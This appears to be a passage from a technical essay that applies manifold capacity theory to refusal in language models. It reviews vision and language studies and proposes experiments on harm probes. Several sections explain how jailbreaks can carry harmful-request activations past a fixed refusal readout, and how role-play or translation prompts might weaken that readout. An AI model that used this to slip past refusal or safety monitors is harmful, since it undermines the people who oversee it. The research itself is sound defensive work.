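For two clouds, the GLUE formula is N_crit = 2D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²)). The table shows some values for a utility Ψ of 0.9.

| Dimension *D* | Radius *R* | N_crit | Capacity α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 11.1 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.8 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1 | 22.2 | 0.09 |

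In the first row, 2 × 10 = 20 and 0.9 × (1 + 4) = 4.5, and dividing the first by the second gives about 4.4. A dimension of about 10 and a utility of about 0.9 are realistic for image classes. Chou and colleagues measured dimensions between about 6 and 13 and utilities between 0.89 and 0.96 in pretrained image networks. Nobody knows yet whether harmful requests have similar values.

Refusal training could lower N_crit by making the model's representations of harmful requests more alike. A model that gives the same apology to every harmful request needs little information about the topic when it starts to answer, so the cloud of these representations may be most compact at the formatting tokens just before the answer. Training could also lower the radius by moving the clouds' centres away from the origin, without shrinking either cloud.

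The prediction risks being circular because the GLUE formula holds by construction, so with Ψ fixed, N_crit has to fall when R and D do. But Ψ can change too. For a radius of 1, if D fell from 10 to 5 while Ψ fell from 0.9 to 0.45, N_crit would stay at 11.1.

A fair test therefore needs measures of size that do not come from the same calculation. Kirsanov and colleagues measured a cloud's radius as the largest distance between any two of its points, and its dimension as the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions needed to account for 80–90% of the cloud's variance. Prediction 2 implies that when both measures fall during refusal training, N_crit will usually fall too. The prediction would be wrong if training repeatedly shrank the clouds on both measures without changing N_crit. If N_crit fell while the clouds kept their size, the cause would have to be a change in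 their position or orientation.

### Prediction 3: resistance to worst-case shifts depends on the margin

*The smallest shift that flips a linear readout depends on the readout's margin, and high capacity does not guarantee a large one.*

A short calculation links shifts to margins. Let **w** be the readout's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and θ its threshold. Let y be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. An activation **x** is on the correct side of the boundary and at least ε away from it if y(**w**·**x** − θ) ≥ ε.

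1. A shift **δ** changes the score by **w**·**δ**.
2. Of all shifts no longer than ε, the most damaging one points straight at the boundary. It is **δ** = −εy**w**, and it moves the score by ε in the wrong direction.
3. After that shift, the activation has not crossed the boundary if y(**w**·**x** − θ) − ε ≥ 0, which is the condition for a distance of at least ε.

Tolerating every shift up to length ε is therefore the same as having a margin of at least ε. In the toy example from the first section, the margin was 2.5. The shift (−1.5, −2), which has length 2.5, moves the harmful request from (5, 5) to (3.5, 3), which is on the boundary.

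Capacity is an average over random projections and can be high even when the margin is tiny. For example, if one harmful and one harmless activation are each 100 units from the origin and 1 unit apart, N_crit is 1.5 and capacity is 1.3, higher than any value in the table above. But the best readout through the origin has a margin of 0.5, so shifting an activation by half a percent of its length is enough to flip its classification.

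*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes the same gap in terms of tubes. To withstand every shift up to ε, a classifier must be correct everywhere within ε of each class's manifold. This region, the tube, extends in every dimension of the space even if the manifold extends in only a few, so a classifier can classify every request correctly and still misclassify much of the tube.

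The tube can also have a far lower capacity than the cloud. Suppose two points lie opposite each other in 4,096 dimensions, each at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Their N_crit is 0.5. If each point becomes a ball of radius 0.5, representing all the shifts a readout should tolerate, N_crit rises to about 1,024. Capacity measured on ordinary requests doesn't account for the need to tolerate these shifts.

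#### A limit on the average distance

The margin depends on the single worst request. For the average request, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that if two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no mistakes, the average distance from an activation to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means. In the toy example, this limit is 3.19 and the average is 3.18. The limit holds however the classifier was trained, so half the distance between the mean harmful and harmless activations caps the average robustness of any perfect linear readout at that layer. Because layers differ in scale, the cap should be compared with the typical length of an activation.

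The same paper gives an example of a perfect classifier that is easy to fool. It has to tell images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter. No linear classifier can detect the orientation, but one that adds up the brightness gets every image right. A barely visible change in brightness reverses its output. A readout for harm could have the same weakness if it relied on a faint regularity in how people word harmful requests.

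#### Random shifts and chosen shifts

Most shifts are much less damaging than the worst one. In N dimensions, a random shift of length ε typically moves a readout's score by about ε/√N. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 64 times less than a shift of the same length directly toward the boundary. A model can therefore withstand a lot of random noise even if a small shift directly toward the boundary would push it across.

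*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyzes the cases between these extremes, where an attacker can move an activation only within a random set of m directions but can find the best shift within that set. For a linear classifier in N dimensions, the attacker needs a shift about √(N/m) times as long as the worst-case one. With 41 of 4,096 directions, or 1%, the factor is about 10. The result also holds approximately for curved boundaries that do not bend too sharply. Someone who tries many rewordings of a request is probably between the extremes too, though the directions that wording can reach are unlikely to be random.

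Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found this effect in real data, using a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fours from fives. It classified 93% of the test images correctly. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, but a well-chosen shift averaging only 0.08 changed the classifier's answer. Random shifts had to be longer than 0.97 before more than 1% of them changed the answer.

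If the clouds overlap, no readout has a positive margin over all the points, but a related result still applies. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that training a linear classifier against the worst possible shifts of the training points, with the total shift limited to a fixed amount, is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Choosing how strongly to regularise a probe therefore also means choosing which shifts it should withstand.

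The algebra holds exactly for a linear readout, but it may not hold for a whole model, whose later layers are nonlinear. If random shifts stopped refusals about as often as equally long shifts along a readout's weights, the model's refusals could not depend mainly on that readout. The claim about capacity would be wrong if capacity reliably predicted resistance to worst-case shifts even among models with equal margins.

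### Prediction 4: a jailbreak can merge the clouds or move one of them

*A successful jailbreak will either make harmful requests overlap with harmless ones or carry them past a fixed readout while a refitted readout can still separate them.*

The toy example can show both. Its readout, 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* with a threshold of 4.5, originally catches the harmful requests at (5, 5), (4, 7), (7, 5) and (6, 6).

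Suppose a jailbreak shifts all four harmful requests by (−4, −5), to (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1). Two of these points coincide with harmless requests, so their activations no longer carry the information about harm, and no readout of any kind could sort all the requests correctly.

Suppose instead that the shift is (0, −6). The harmful requests move to (5, −1), (4, 1), (7, −1) and (6, 0), and their scores range from 2.2 to 3.6. The old readout again misses all of them. But the values of *a* have not changed, and are still at least 4 for the harmful requests and at most 2 for the harmless ones. A new readout that uses only *a*, with a threshold of 3, therefore sorts every request correctly.

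The model complies after either jailbreak, but the two call for different defences. If the jailbreak causes an overlap, a monitor has to use another layer or token, or the model's answer. If it causes a shift past the readout, a monitor trained on jailbroken examples could still work.

Kirsanov and colleagues drew the same distinction for ordinary classification. A language model can fail because its categories are tangled or because its output layer is misaligned with categories that are well separated, and measuring capacity can distinguish the two. When they gave models five worked examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples chosen. Capacity was nearly the same in the best and worst runs, which points to a misaligned readout. For refusal, *HARC* hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress activity along the refusal direction whether or not the signal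 of harm is still present. If the signal is still present, such a jailbreak would be a case of activity shifting past a fixed readout.

The shift should be more common than the overlap because it takes movement along only one direction, while an overlap requires harmful requests to lose whatever sets them apart in all the other directions. This is a general expectation about high-dimensional spaces, and a particular jailbreak may be an exception.

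By Prediction 1, a refitted probe will always separate a few hundred training prompts in 4,096 dimensions, even after a complete overlap, so researchers can't detect the overlap from training accuracy. They can detect it when held-out accuracy drops to chance and N_crit rises to about half the number of prompts. A refitted probe may also succeed simply by detecting the jailbreak text if the same text is wrapped around every harmful prompt in the test and none of the harmless ones. Researchers can prevent this by putting the same wrapper around the harmless prompts.

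Some jailbreaks might make a model comply while its activations for harmful requests stay on the refusal side of the readout that normally governs its behaviour. The prediction would be wrong for those jailbreaks. Refusal would then depend on something that a linear readout at that layer and token does not capture, such as processing that happens several words into the answer.

### Prediction 5: a very compact harmful cloud generalises poorly

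*Among models that do equally well on familiar harmful requests, those with the most compressed harmful clouds will do worst on unfamiliar kinds of harm.*

This is a conjecture, because capacity theory describes only the clouds a researcher has measured. The idea comes from image recognition, where Chou and colleagues found that networks with unusually low D and Ψ tended to do worse on new classes of image. They suggest that such networks rely on a small set of features, which may include shortcuts. For instance, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them and fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

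The equivalent for refusal would be a model that recognises harm by a few alarming words. Its harmful cloud could be compact and easy to separate, as in Prediction 2, because the familiar harmful requests all contain those words. But a new kind of harmful request worded differently might fall outside the cloud, so compression would help with the requests in the training data but hurt with others.

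In the two examples under Prediction 2, a pair of clouds with D = 10 and Ψ = 0.9 has the same N_crit as a pair with D = 5 and Ψ = 0.45, if the radius is 1 in both, so measuring capacity would not distinguish them. Prediction 5 favours the model with the larger D and Ψ.

The analogy with images is imperfect in two respects. First, Chou and colleagues trained a new linear readout for each set of new classes, whereas a deployed model must judge a new kind of harm with its existing readout. Second, the pattern did not extend to corrupted versions of familiar images, such as noisy or pixellated ones, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best guide. A misspelt or reworded version of a familiar harmful request may be closer to a corrupted image than to a new class. The conjecture therefore concerns new categories of harm, and gives little reason to expect that models with compact clouds handle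 disguised requests worse.

To test this conjecture, researchers could train several versions of one model to refuse harmful requests, leaving out a category such as financial fraud, and keep only the versions that are equally accurate on the trained categories. They would then measure D and Ψ for harmful requests from the trained categories and count how often each version refuses fraud requests. The conjecture would be wrong if the versions with the lowest D and Ψ refused fraud requests as often as the others did and refused no more harmless requests.

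## Tests of capacity measures in vision networks

Predictions 3 and 5 have close counterparts in image recognition, where two studies compared the geometry of networks with their robustness. One studied small adversarial changes to images, and the other studied classes of image the networks had never seen. SueYeon Chung, who helped develop the original theory, is an author of both, so neither is an independent check on the theory's usefulness.

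### Clouds made from a single image

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network misclassify it. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) measured how such changes affect capacity. They compared four versions of ResNet50, a widely used image network, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One had ordinary training, and another had adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. The other two first passed each image through a simulation of the primate visual cortex that adds random noise, so the same image gives slightly different activations each time.

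The study used two kinds of cloud. Each of the 50 class clouds contained 50 images from one class. For the single-image clouds, Dapello and colleagues took 100 images and made 50 altered versions of each. They made each version by altering the image at random and then taking one step in a direction that increased the network's error, without changing any pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. For these clouds, capacity measures how easily a linear readout can sort all 100 into two random groups. It is high when all versions of an image produce similar activations.

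When each cloud is a finite sample of M points, capacity lies between 2/M and 2. In a network without noise, 50 copies of an unaltered image give 50 identical activations, so the cloud is a single point and capacity is 2, as in Cover's theorem. Capacity is lowest when the points in a cloud are as scattered as unrelated points. A readout can still separate two points per dimension, but each cloud contains M points, so capacity is 2/M, or 0.04 for 50 points.

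Dapello and colleagues treat 2/M as the lower bound on capacity, and all their measurements were above it. The theory allows lower values. Fifty points spread in at most 49 directions, so the general inequality 1/α ≤ 1/2 + D_full puts the minimum at about 0.02. Both bounds fall as the number of points grows. With 500 points per cloud, 2/M would be 0.004, so a capacity of 0.05 could be close to the minimum in a study that used 50 points per cloud and far above it in one that used 500.

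### Two routes to robustness

With the largest image alterations, the width (R√D) of single-image clouds grew from layer to layer in the standard network but stayed roughly constant in the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training evidently made the network map small changes in the pixels to small changes in the activations.

The noisy networks also resisted attacks better than the standard one, but their single-image clouds widened too. Noise alone had already spread each image into a cloud. In one of these networks, capacity for unaltered images was only 0.13 just after the noise was added and 0.91 at the last layer before classification. Dapello and colleagues therefore divided the capacity for altered images by the capacity for unaltered ones. In the noisy networks, this ratio stayed stable under weak attacks, which suggests that the attacks moved activations no further than the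 noise did. In a separate test, a linear classifier was less able to distinguish attacked from unattacked versions of an image as the attack became weaker.

Capacity alone therefore does not rank networks by robustness, in line with Prediction 3. In a parallel experiment on speech, a word-recognition network with added noise resisted attacks better than the same network trained without noise, yet its clouds had a lower capacity at the last layer before classification. Each cloud was built from one sound clip and its randomly altered versions. Language models do not normally add noise to their activations, so the comparison between standard and adversarial training is more relevant to refusal.

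When each cloud was a whole class, higher capacity at the last layer before classification went with higher accuracy across the four image networks and several attack strengths. Stronger attacks made the class clouds wider and their centres more correlated. The clouds widened fastest in the standard network and slowest in the adversarially trained one. But the researchers measured these capacities on images they had already attacked, so the results do not show that capacity on ordinary images could have predicted the loss of accuracy.

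As a control, Dapello and colleagues repeated the single-image analysis using the same random alterations for every network and got largely the same results. The attack method therefore did not create the differences between networks. The results also suggest that this kind of capacity reflects general sensitivity to small changes, whereas Prediction 3 concerns the single most damaging direction.

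### New classes for equally accurate networks

Chou and colleagues (2026) asked whether geometry measured on familiar images could be used to predict failures on unfamiliar ones. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each type, they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks classified more than 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images correctly.

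The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its activations to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. The probe's accuracy on held-out images measured how well the network's features transferred. Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly on this test.

As Prediction 5 assumes, low D and low Ψ on the familiar classes went with poor transfer. A conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlations for 16 combinations of network, training method and new dataset:

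| Measured on CIFAR-10 test images | Correlation with transfer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Effective dimension *D* | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Effective utility Ψ | 0.62 to 0.94 |
| Effective radius *R* | −0.93 to 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 to 0.76 |

A smaller cloud radius correlated with better transfer in 13 of the 16 settings. The warning sign is a cloud that spreads in few directions and has low utility, not small size alone.

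### Choosing between two sets of weights

Chou and colleagues then tried the same idea on 20 network designs from a public library, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet. If D and Ψ were both higher for one set, by more than the measurement error, they predicted that this set would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They tested transfer on nine new datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

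The results varied across designs such as RegNet, WideResNet and ViT. The first two are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Design | Weights | *D* | Ψ | ImageNet accuracy | Flowers | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_X (1.6GF) | Older | 11.35 | 0.935 | 77.0% | 88.3% | 54.0% | 91.9% |
| | Newer | 9.19 | 0.908 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 40.5% | 92.4% |
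| WideResNet (50_2) | Older | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.5% | 81.1% | 42.3% | 92.0% |
| | Newer | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.6% | 82.3% | 47.5% | 93.2% |
| ViT (H_14) | Older | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.7% | 99.6% | 85.5% | 96.3% |
| | Newer | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.6% | 99.6% | 88.9% | 96.7% |

The paper reports that the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%. The 126 comparisons cover the 14 designs in the results table, each tested on nine datasets, but the paper also says that the geometry yielded predictions for 15 designs. The poster includes the fifteenth, for which the prediction was right on five of nine datasets. Adding it changes the total only slightly, to 97 of 135 (72%).

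The choice of baseline matters more. The more accurate weights won only 40 of the 126 comparisons in the table, or 32%. (The published 37% equals 67 out of 180, so it probably covers all 20 designs.) But the geometry favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The geometry was right in seven more, and that difference comes entirely from WideResNet.

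The geometric measurements still seem to have identified the designs for which the older weights had an advantage. If the 37% does cover all 20 designs, the newer weights did better in about half the comparisons for the five designs where the geometry was inconclusive, but in only 29% for those where it favoured the older weights. However, eight of the 14 designs in the table belong to the RegNet family, so they are far from independent tests.

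Chou and colleagues also tried several simpler measures, including the participation ratio, with prediction accuracies ranging from 62% to 76%. Some did slightly better than D and Ψ. The result therefore supports a link between compressed clouds and poor transfer more than it supports capacity theory in particular.

The predictions were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons for the three vision transformers. This is a poor sign for predictions about refusal, since language models are also transformers, but three designs are too few to settle the matter. There is also some evidence that vision networks and chat models respond similarly to adversarial training. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that applying it only to the last layer did little to make a vision transformer or Llama 2, a model of the type used in chatbots, more robust, but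 did make another type of language model more robust. Chou and colleagues describe extending their approach to language as an open challenge.

### Why compression can help and then hurt

A smaller D should make clouds easier to separate (Prediction 2), but in these results it is linked to poor transfer. The RegNet in the table shows both effects. If its two sets of weights have the same radius, the GLUE formula gives the newer set an N_crit about 17% lower, so its ImageNet classes are easier to separate. But the newer set does much worse on flowers and cars.

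The two findings are compatible because they concern different labels. N_crit measures how well the activations separate the classes under study, and information irrelevant to those classes only makes them harder to separate. A network trained to tell cats from dogs could discard coat colour, and its activation clouds would then spread in fewer directions, but a new probe could not use those activations to tell ginger cats from grey ones.

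*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) describes a theory of learning from a few examples that estimates how often an example lies closer to a member of another class than to a member of its own. In this theory too, a higher dimension lowers the error, other things being equal. A plausible reason is that distances add up differences over many directions, so chance differences tend to cancel out. Manifold capacity theory is stricter because it requires the readout to classify every point correctly, and extra directions of spread create more points that could end up on the wrong side.

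More dimensions do not always improve generalisation, however. Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have a very high D and generalise badly. Their finding applies to networks that have already learned the familiar classes about equally well. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that compression can improve generalisation, but that too much of it helps a network tell known classes apart at the expense of transfer.

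Studies also use "dimension" for quantities other than D, so two recent results are not evidence about D. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that higher effective dimension correlated with higher ImageNet accuracy across 52 networks. That measure ignores class labels, so it can rise because the classes lie further apart in more directions, even if each class is compact. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) relates robustness to the dimension of the set of images, rather than of activations, that a network assigns to a class with high confidence.

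### The exception for corrupted images

The pattern did not hold for corrupted images (see Prediction 5). Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images with added noise, fog and other defects. The classes were unchanged, so the networks used their original classifiers rather than a new probe. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, but it was not always reliable, and the geometric patterns varied with the type of corruption.

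The results for pets hint at a similar limit. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the pet dataset, with its 37 breeds of cat and dog, was probably the least novel of the nine. The geometric predictions were right for only four of the 14 designs in the table on pets, compared with 13 on flowers. Compression may matter mainly when the new task needs information that the old one did not.

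### Is a jailbreak a new class or a corruption?

Prediction 5 concerns unfamiliar kinds of harm. It may also apply to jailbreaks, depending on which of the two tests they resemble. Nobody appears to have examined this for D and Ψ, so the arguments here are by analogy.

Jailbreaks can be compared to corrupted images because both leave the correct label unchanged and both require the model to use its existing readout. A request for a bomb recipe is still harmful when someone misspells or translates it. On this view, a model's refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests would predict its resistance to jailbreaks better than the shape of its activation clouds would.

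But some jailbreaks change a request far more than fog or noise changes a photograph. A request presented as a scene from a novel may share almost no wording with the examples in refusal training. It resembles the cow on a beach from Prediction 5, which the network fails to recognise even though the label and the classifier are unchanged. Noise and fog do not replace the grass with sand, so the corruption test reveals little about this kind of failure. A model that relies on alarming words could fail in the same way when a jailbreak removes them.

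Attackers also choose jailbreaks because they work, whereas image corruptions such as fog aren't chosen to fool a particular network. In that respect, jailbreaks are closer to the adversarial examples in the study by Dapello and colleagues, although those examples changed each image only slightly and a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt.

Image corruption is probably the better analogy for misspellings and other surface changes to a request, while the cow on the beach is probably the better one for jailbreaks that replace the request's context. Only the new-class test found a link with D and Ψ. The researchers trained a new probe for that test, so it doesn't exactly match either kind of jailbreak. It most resembles a developer fitting a new safety probe to a frozen model to catch an unfamiliar type of request.

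The experiment proposed for Prediction 5 could test this distinction with little extra work. Researchers would attack the versions of a model that refuse ordinary harmful requests equally often, using harmful requests that are misspelt or set in fiction. If narrow features are the problem, the versions with low D and Ψ should refuse fewer of the fictional requests than the other versions do, but not fewer of the misspelt ones.

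## Capacity measured inside language models

Vision networks provide only indirect evidence about refusal, but researchers have also measured capacity in language models, in three studies covering word classes, text classification and step-by-step reasoning. SueYeon Chung is also an author of all three, so they are not independent of the theory's developers.

### Word classes in BERT

Mamou, Le and colleagues were the first to apply the theory to transformers, in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020). They mainly studied BERT, an early language model trained to fill in hidden words, and checked their results on four other models. They grouped activations by word, by part of speech and by several other linguistic labels, with 50 examples per class.

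When a word was hidden, the activation at its position started with no information about it. The classes became easier to separate from layer to layer, while the clouds' radius, dimension and centre correlations all fell, in line with Prediction 2. When the word was visible, the trend mostly reversed. Each word enters the model with its own vector, so the words are well separated at the start and become more mixed as the model adds information from the context. The exception was a set of 25 words, such as "close" and "back", that can be several parts of speech. Their part-of-speech clouds became easier to separate with depth, most of all in the middle layers.

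Something similar may happen with harmful requests, though this is an inference from BERT. The word "bomb" is visible at its own token, so high capacity there in an early layer might reflect only vocabulary. The last formatting token before the reply is more like a masked word in BERT. It is the same for every request, so any separation there comes from information the model has brought in from earlier tokens.

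Mamou and colleagues also found that, for visible words in BERT, capacity for part of speech fell with depth, although earlier researchers had found that probes for part of speech became more accurate. They reproduced the rise in accuracy when they trained a classifier on 80% of the data. When they trained it on only 10%, its accuracy fell with depth, as capacity did. In this case, at least, capacity tracked how well a readout could learn from few examples.

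Training BERT to label parts of speech also raised capacity, from 0.09 at the first training step to 0.24 at the fiftieth. Over the same steps, the model's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels, rose from 0.04 to 0.87. With 50 examples per class, randomly assigned labels would give a capacity of about 0.04.

### How prompts change the geometry

Kirsanov and colleagues studied how prompts that set a classification task change a model's activations. They used two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and sentences that each had a sentiment, a topic and an intent. Some prompts gave an instruction that named the categories, and others gave between 1 and 40 worked examples. The researchers also used soft prompts, which are vectors that they optimised directly and placed in front of the text.

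With five examples or fewer, the model was less accurate than with the instruction, but its capacity at the last token was higher. The examples had therefore separated the categories better, but the model's output layer did not make full use of that separation. The researchers then swapped the category names in the examples, so that joyful sentences carried the label "Anger". Accuracy collapsed, but capacity stayed close to its value with the correct names, so the model could still tell the sentiments apart, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

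The results also depended on which activations the researchers measured. In activations averaged over the words of the sentence, worked examples raised capacity in the early and middle layers, and the instruction had little effect. At the last token, the instruction raised capacity from about layer 8 onwards.

Prompts for one task also changed how separable the labels for other tasks were. For example, worked examples of topic classification made sentiment easier to separate at the last token in earlier layers but harder in the final ones. Soft prompts reduced capacity for the irrelevant labels even more. Dimension fell for both relevant and irrelevant labels, so the loss of capacity must have come from how the clouds lay relative to each other and to the origin. This is a reason for caution about Prediction 2, since the dimension of clouds can fall while they become harder to separate.

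It also suggests that a jailbreak could work by asking the model to translate or role-play, which might lower the manifold capacity for harmfulness in the final layers because harmfulness is irrelevant to those tasks. This is speculation, and the models in this study had no refusal training.

### A pulse of capacity during reasoning

Chun and colleagues tracked capacity as a model worked through a problem. In the first task, the model evaluated logical expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)), where "xor" means that exactly one side is true. They used 256 expressions, half of them true. Each had 31 operations arranged in a tree, with each result feeding into a "parent" operation above it until one answer was left.

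The second task was closer to ordinary language. The model read a short description of an applicant, with details such as age, income and credit score, some of them irrelevant. It then had to decide whether the applicant met four criteria, combine the criteria in pairs and give a final verdict. This task also had 256 problems.

The main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, and the researchers repeated parts of the work on three others. The table shows how many of the 256 problems each model got right.

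| Task | Model | Final answer correct | Every step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 254 | 251 |
| Logic | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 248 | 242 |
| Logic | gpt-oss-20b | 200 | 170 |
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 256 | 256 |
| Eligibility, free wording | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 213 | 197 |
| Eligibility, free wording | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 166 | 111 |

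Ministral got only 59% of the logic problems right when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so the written steps improved its accuracy.

For most runs, the researchers had the model answer in a fixed format so they could find the same point in every answer. One such point is the colon after the word "Result", just before the model writes "True" or "False". They split the 256 activations at that colon into two clouds by the correct value of one operation, computed N_crit with the GLUE method, and calculated capacity as α = 2/N_crit. With random labels, capacity would be about 0.016.

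Capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell almost to the random level. It rose again, to a lower peak, when the parent operation required that result. The first rise began in layers 13 to 15 and had spread to all layers by the token before the result. Capacity then fell quickly in the middle layers, while some of the increase remained in the early layers. The same pattern appeared on the eligibility task and in the other models, even when the model reasoned in free wording.

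On the logic task, a linear probe could still recover an operation's result with more than 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations, although capacity was by then close to the random level.

The second peak remained when the researchers had the model leave out the earlier values and, in a stricter version, replace the whole line of logic with asterisks. They ran these tests because the peak might have meant only that the model was about to write the earlier result again.

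### Retained and ready information

Chun and colleagues conclude that probes and capacity measure different states of information. High probe accuracy shows that the model has retained the information somewhere in its activations, while high capacity shows that the information is ready, meaning it is arranged so that a linear readout can easily use it. In their account, the model makes a result ready when a computation needs it and then moves it to where it won't interfere. As evidence, they found that the direction separating "true" from "false" when the model solves an operation is mostly at right angles to the direction separating them when it later recalls the result.

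*Two Speeds of Learning* illustrates how capacity can change while probe accuracy stays the same, using two clouds whose centres lie on a horizontal line. Suppose each centre is 2 units from the midpoint and the horizontal spread has a standard deviation of 1. The best readout, which a trained probe can find, is right 97.7% of the time whatever the vertical spread. A readout tilted by 45 degrees is right 97.5% of the time if the vertical standard deviation is 0.2, but only 65% of the time if it is 5. Capacity is also lower with the larger vertical spread.

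The evidence for "readiness" is that capacity peaks when the model uses a result, but the researchers did not test whether lowering capacity makes the model fail. A result could also be usable at low capacity if the model's weights have learned the one direction that works. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, a neuroscience paper that uses GLUE, interprets capacity more cautiously, as a measure of how suitable the clouds are for learning a classification.

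When capacity is low at one token, the model can still retrieve the information from earlier tokens through attention. Chun and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.72 between how much a parent operation attended to an earlier operation and the earlier operation's capacity at that moment. They note that their tasks have a fixed tree structure, that their models are small or medium-sized, and that capacity misses any information the model uses non-linearly.

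### What this means for probes that detect harm

If the distinction carries over to refusal, a probe that detects harm shows only that the model has retained the information, not that the information is in a form the model is about to act on. A probe might still flag the request when the model is halfway through a harmful answer, much as the probes in the logic task recovered results that the model had finished using.

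*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides independent evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. It reports that steering a model along a refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request is harmful.

Measuring capacity alongside a probe would narrow down the explanation when a model complies with a harmful request:

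| Accuracy of a refitted probe on new prompts | Capacity for harmfulness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The information is ready, but the model's own readout does not use it |
| High | Near the random level | The model has retained the information, but it is not ready |
| Near chance | Near the random level | No linear readout can recover the information at this layer and token |

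The first row corresponds to the prompts with swapped category names, and the second to a finished operation in the logic task. The second row also complicates the test for Prediction 4. A high N_crit alone does not prove that the clouds overlap, because information that is retained but not ready can also produce a high N_crit.

The explanations in the table still need to be tested, and measuring capacity cannot show which one is right. Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals by erasing a single direction, so a model may depend on a narrow readout that works even when capacity is low. It would take an intervention to show whether a drop in capacity causes the model to comply.

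### No measurement on refusal so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a capacity measurement for harmful and harmless requests. The two closest studies do not estimate how many random dimensions a readout would need. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) examines how many dimensions a model uses to represent safety. In a Dartmouth College thesis, Xu compared benign answers, refusals of harmful requests and harmful answers. Xu averaged the activations of the first eight tokens of each response and used a signal-to-noise ratio to find the layers where refusals and harmful answers were furthest apart.

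The measurement would need only an open model, a few hundred prompts and the calculation that Chun and colleagues used. Most of the difficulty is in the choices made before the calculation, several of which could raise or lower the measured capacity for reasons unrelated to refusal.

### Choosing the prompts

Researchers often take harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, took its harmless prompts from ALPACA, a general collection of 52,000 instructions, and its harmful ones from a dataset built for attacks on language models. Prompts from two different sources differ in topic, length and style as well as in harmfulness. Capacity reflects every difference that helps separate the clouds, so the measured value would probably be too high. If the harmful prompts also covered fewer topics, their cloud would have a lower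 *D* for that reason alone.

The remedy is to write the prompts in pairs that share a topic, a length and a sentence pattern, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a police horse?" Matching the wording matters because the models may rely on it. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training on stock refusal phrases makes a model more sensitive to superficial cues. If capacity is high for unmatched prompts and low for matched ones, the model is probably separating prompts by vocabulary or topic more than by harm.

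Another check is to measure the capacity between two sets of harmless prompts, one in the style of each source. If this capacity is as high as the capacity between harmful and harmless prompts, the difference in source could explain the whole result.

Labels need checking by hand, because capacity requires separation without a single error. If 256 activations form two almost point-like clouds on opposite sides of the origin, and each activation deviates very slightly in its own direction, N_crit is about 0.5. One wrong label raises it to about 7, which cuts capacity from 4 to less than 0.3. The same error would lower a probe's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

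Borderline prompts raise a different problem because harm comes in degrees. Mamou and colleagues found that capacity behaved differently for one numerical label, a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence, and suggested that a regression-based measure might suit it better. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) develops a regression version of the theory. Researchers who use the ordinary version should leave borderline prompts out of the main measurement and analyse them separately.

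### Choosing the layer and token

In the logic task, capacity fell from its peak to almost the random level within a few tokens. A study of refusal could easily miss such a peak if it looked at only one token, so it should cover every layer and a run of tokens, from the end of the request through the formatting tokens to the first words of the reply. Reporting only the best of many layer and token combinations would exaggerate capacity, so researchers should choose the combination on one set of prompts and report the capacity on another.

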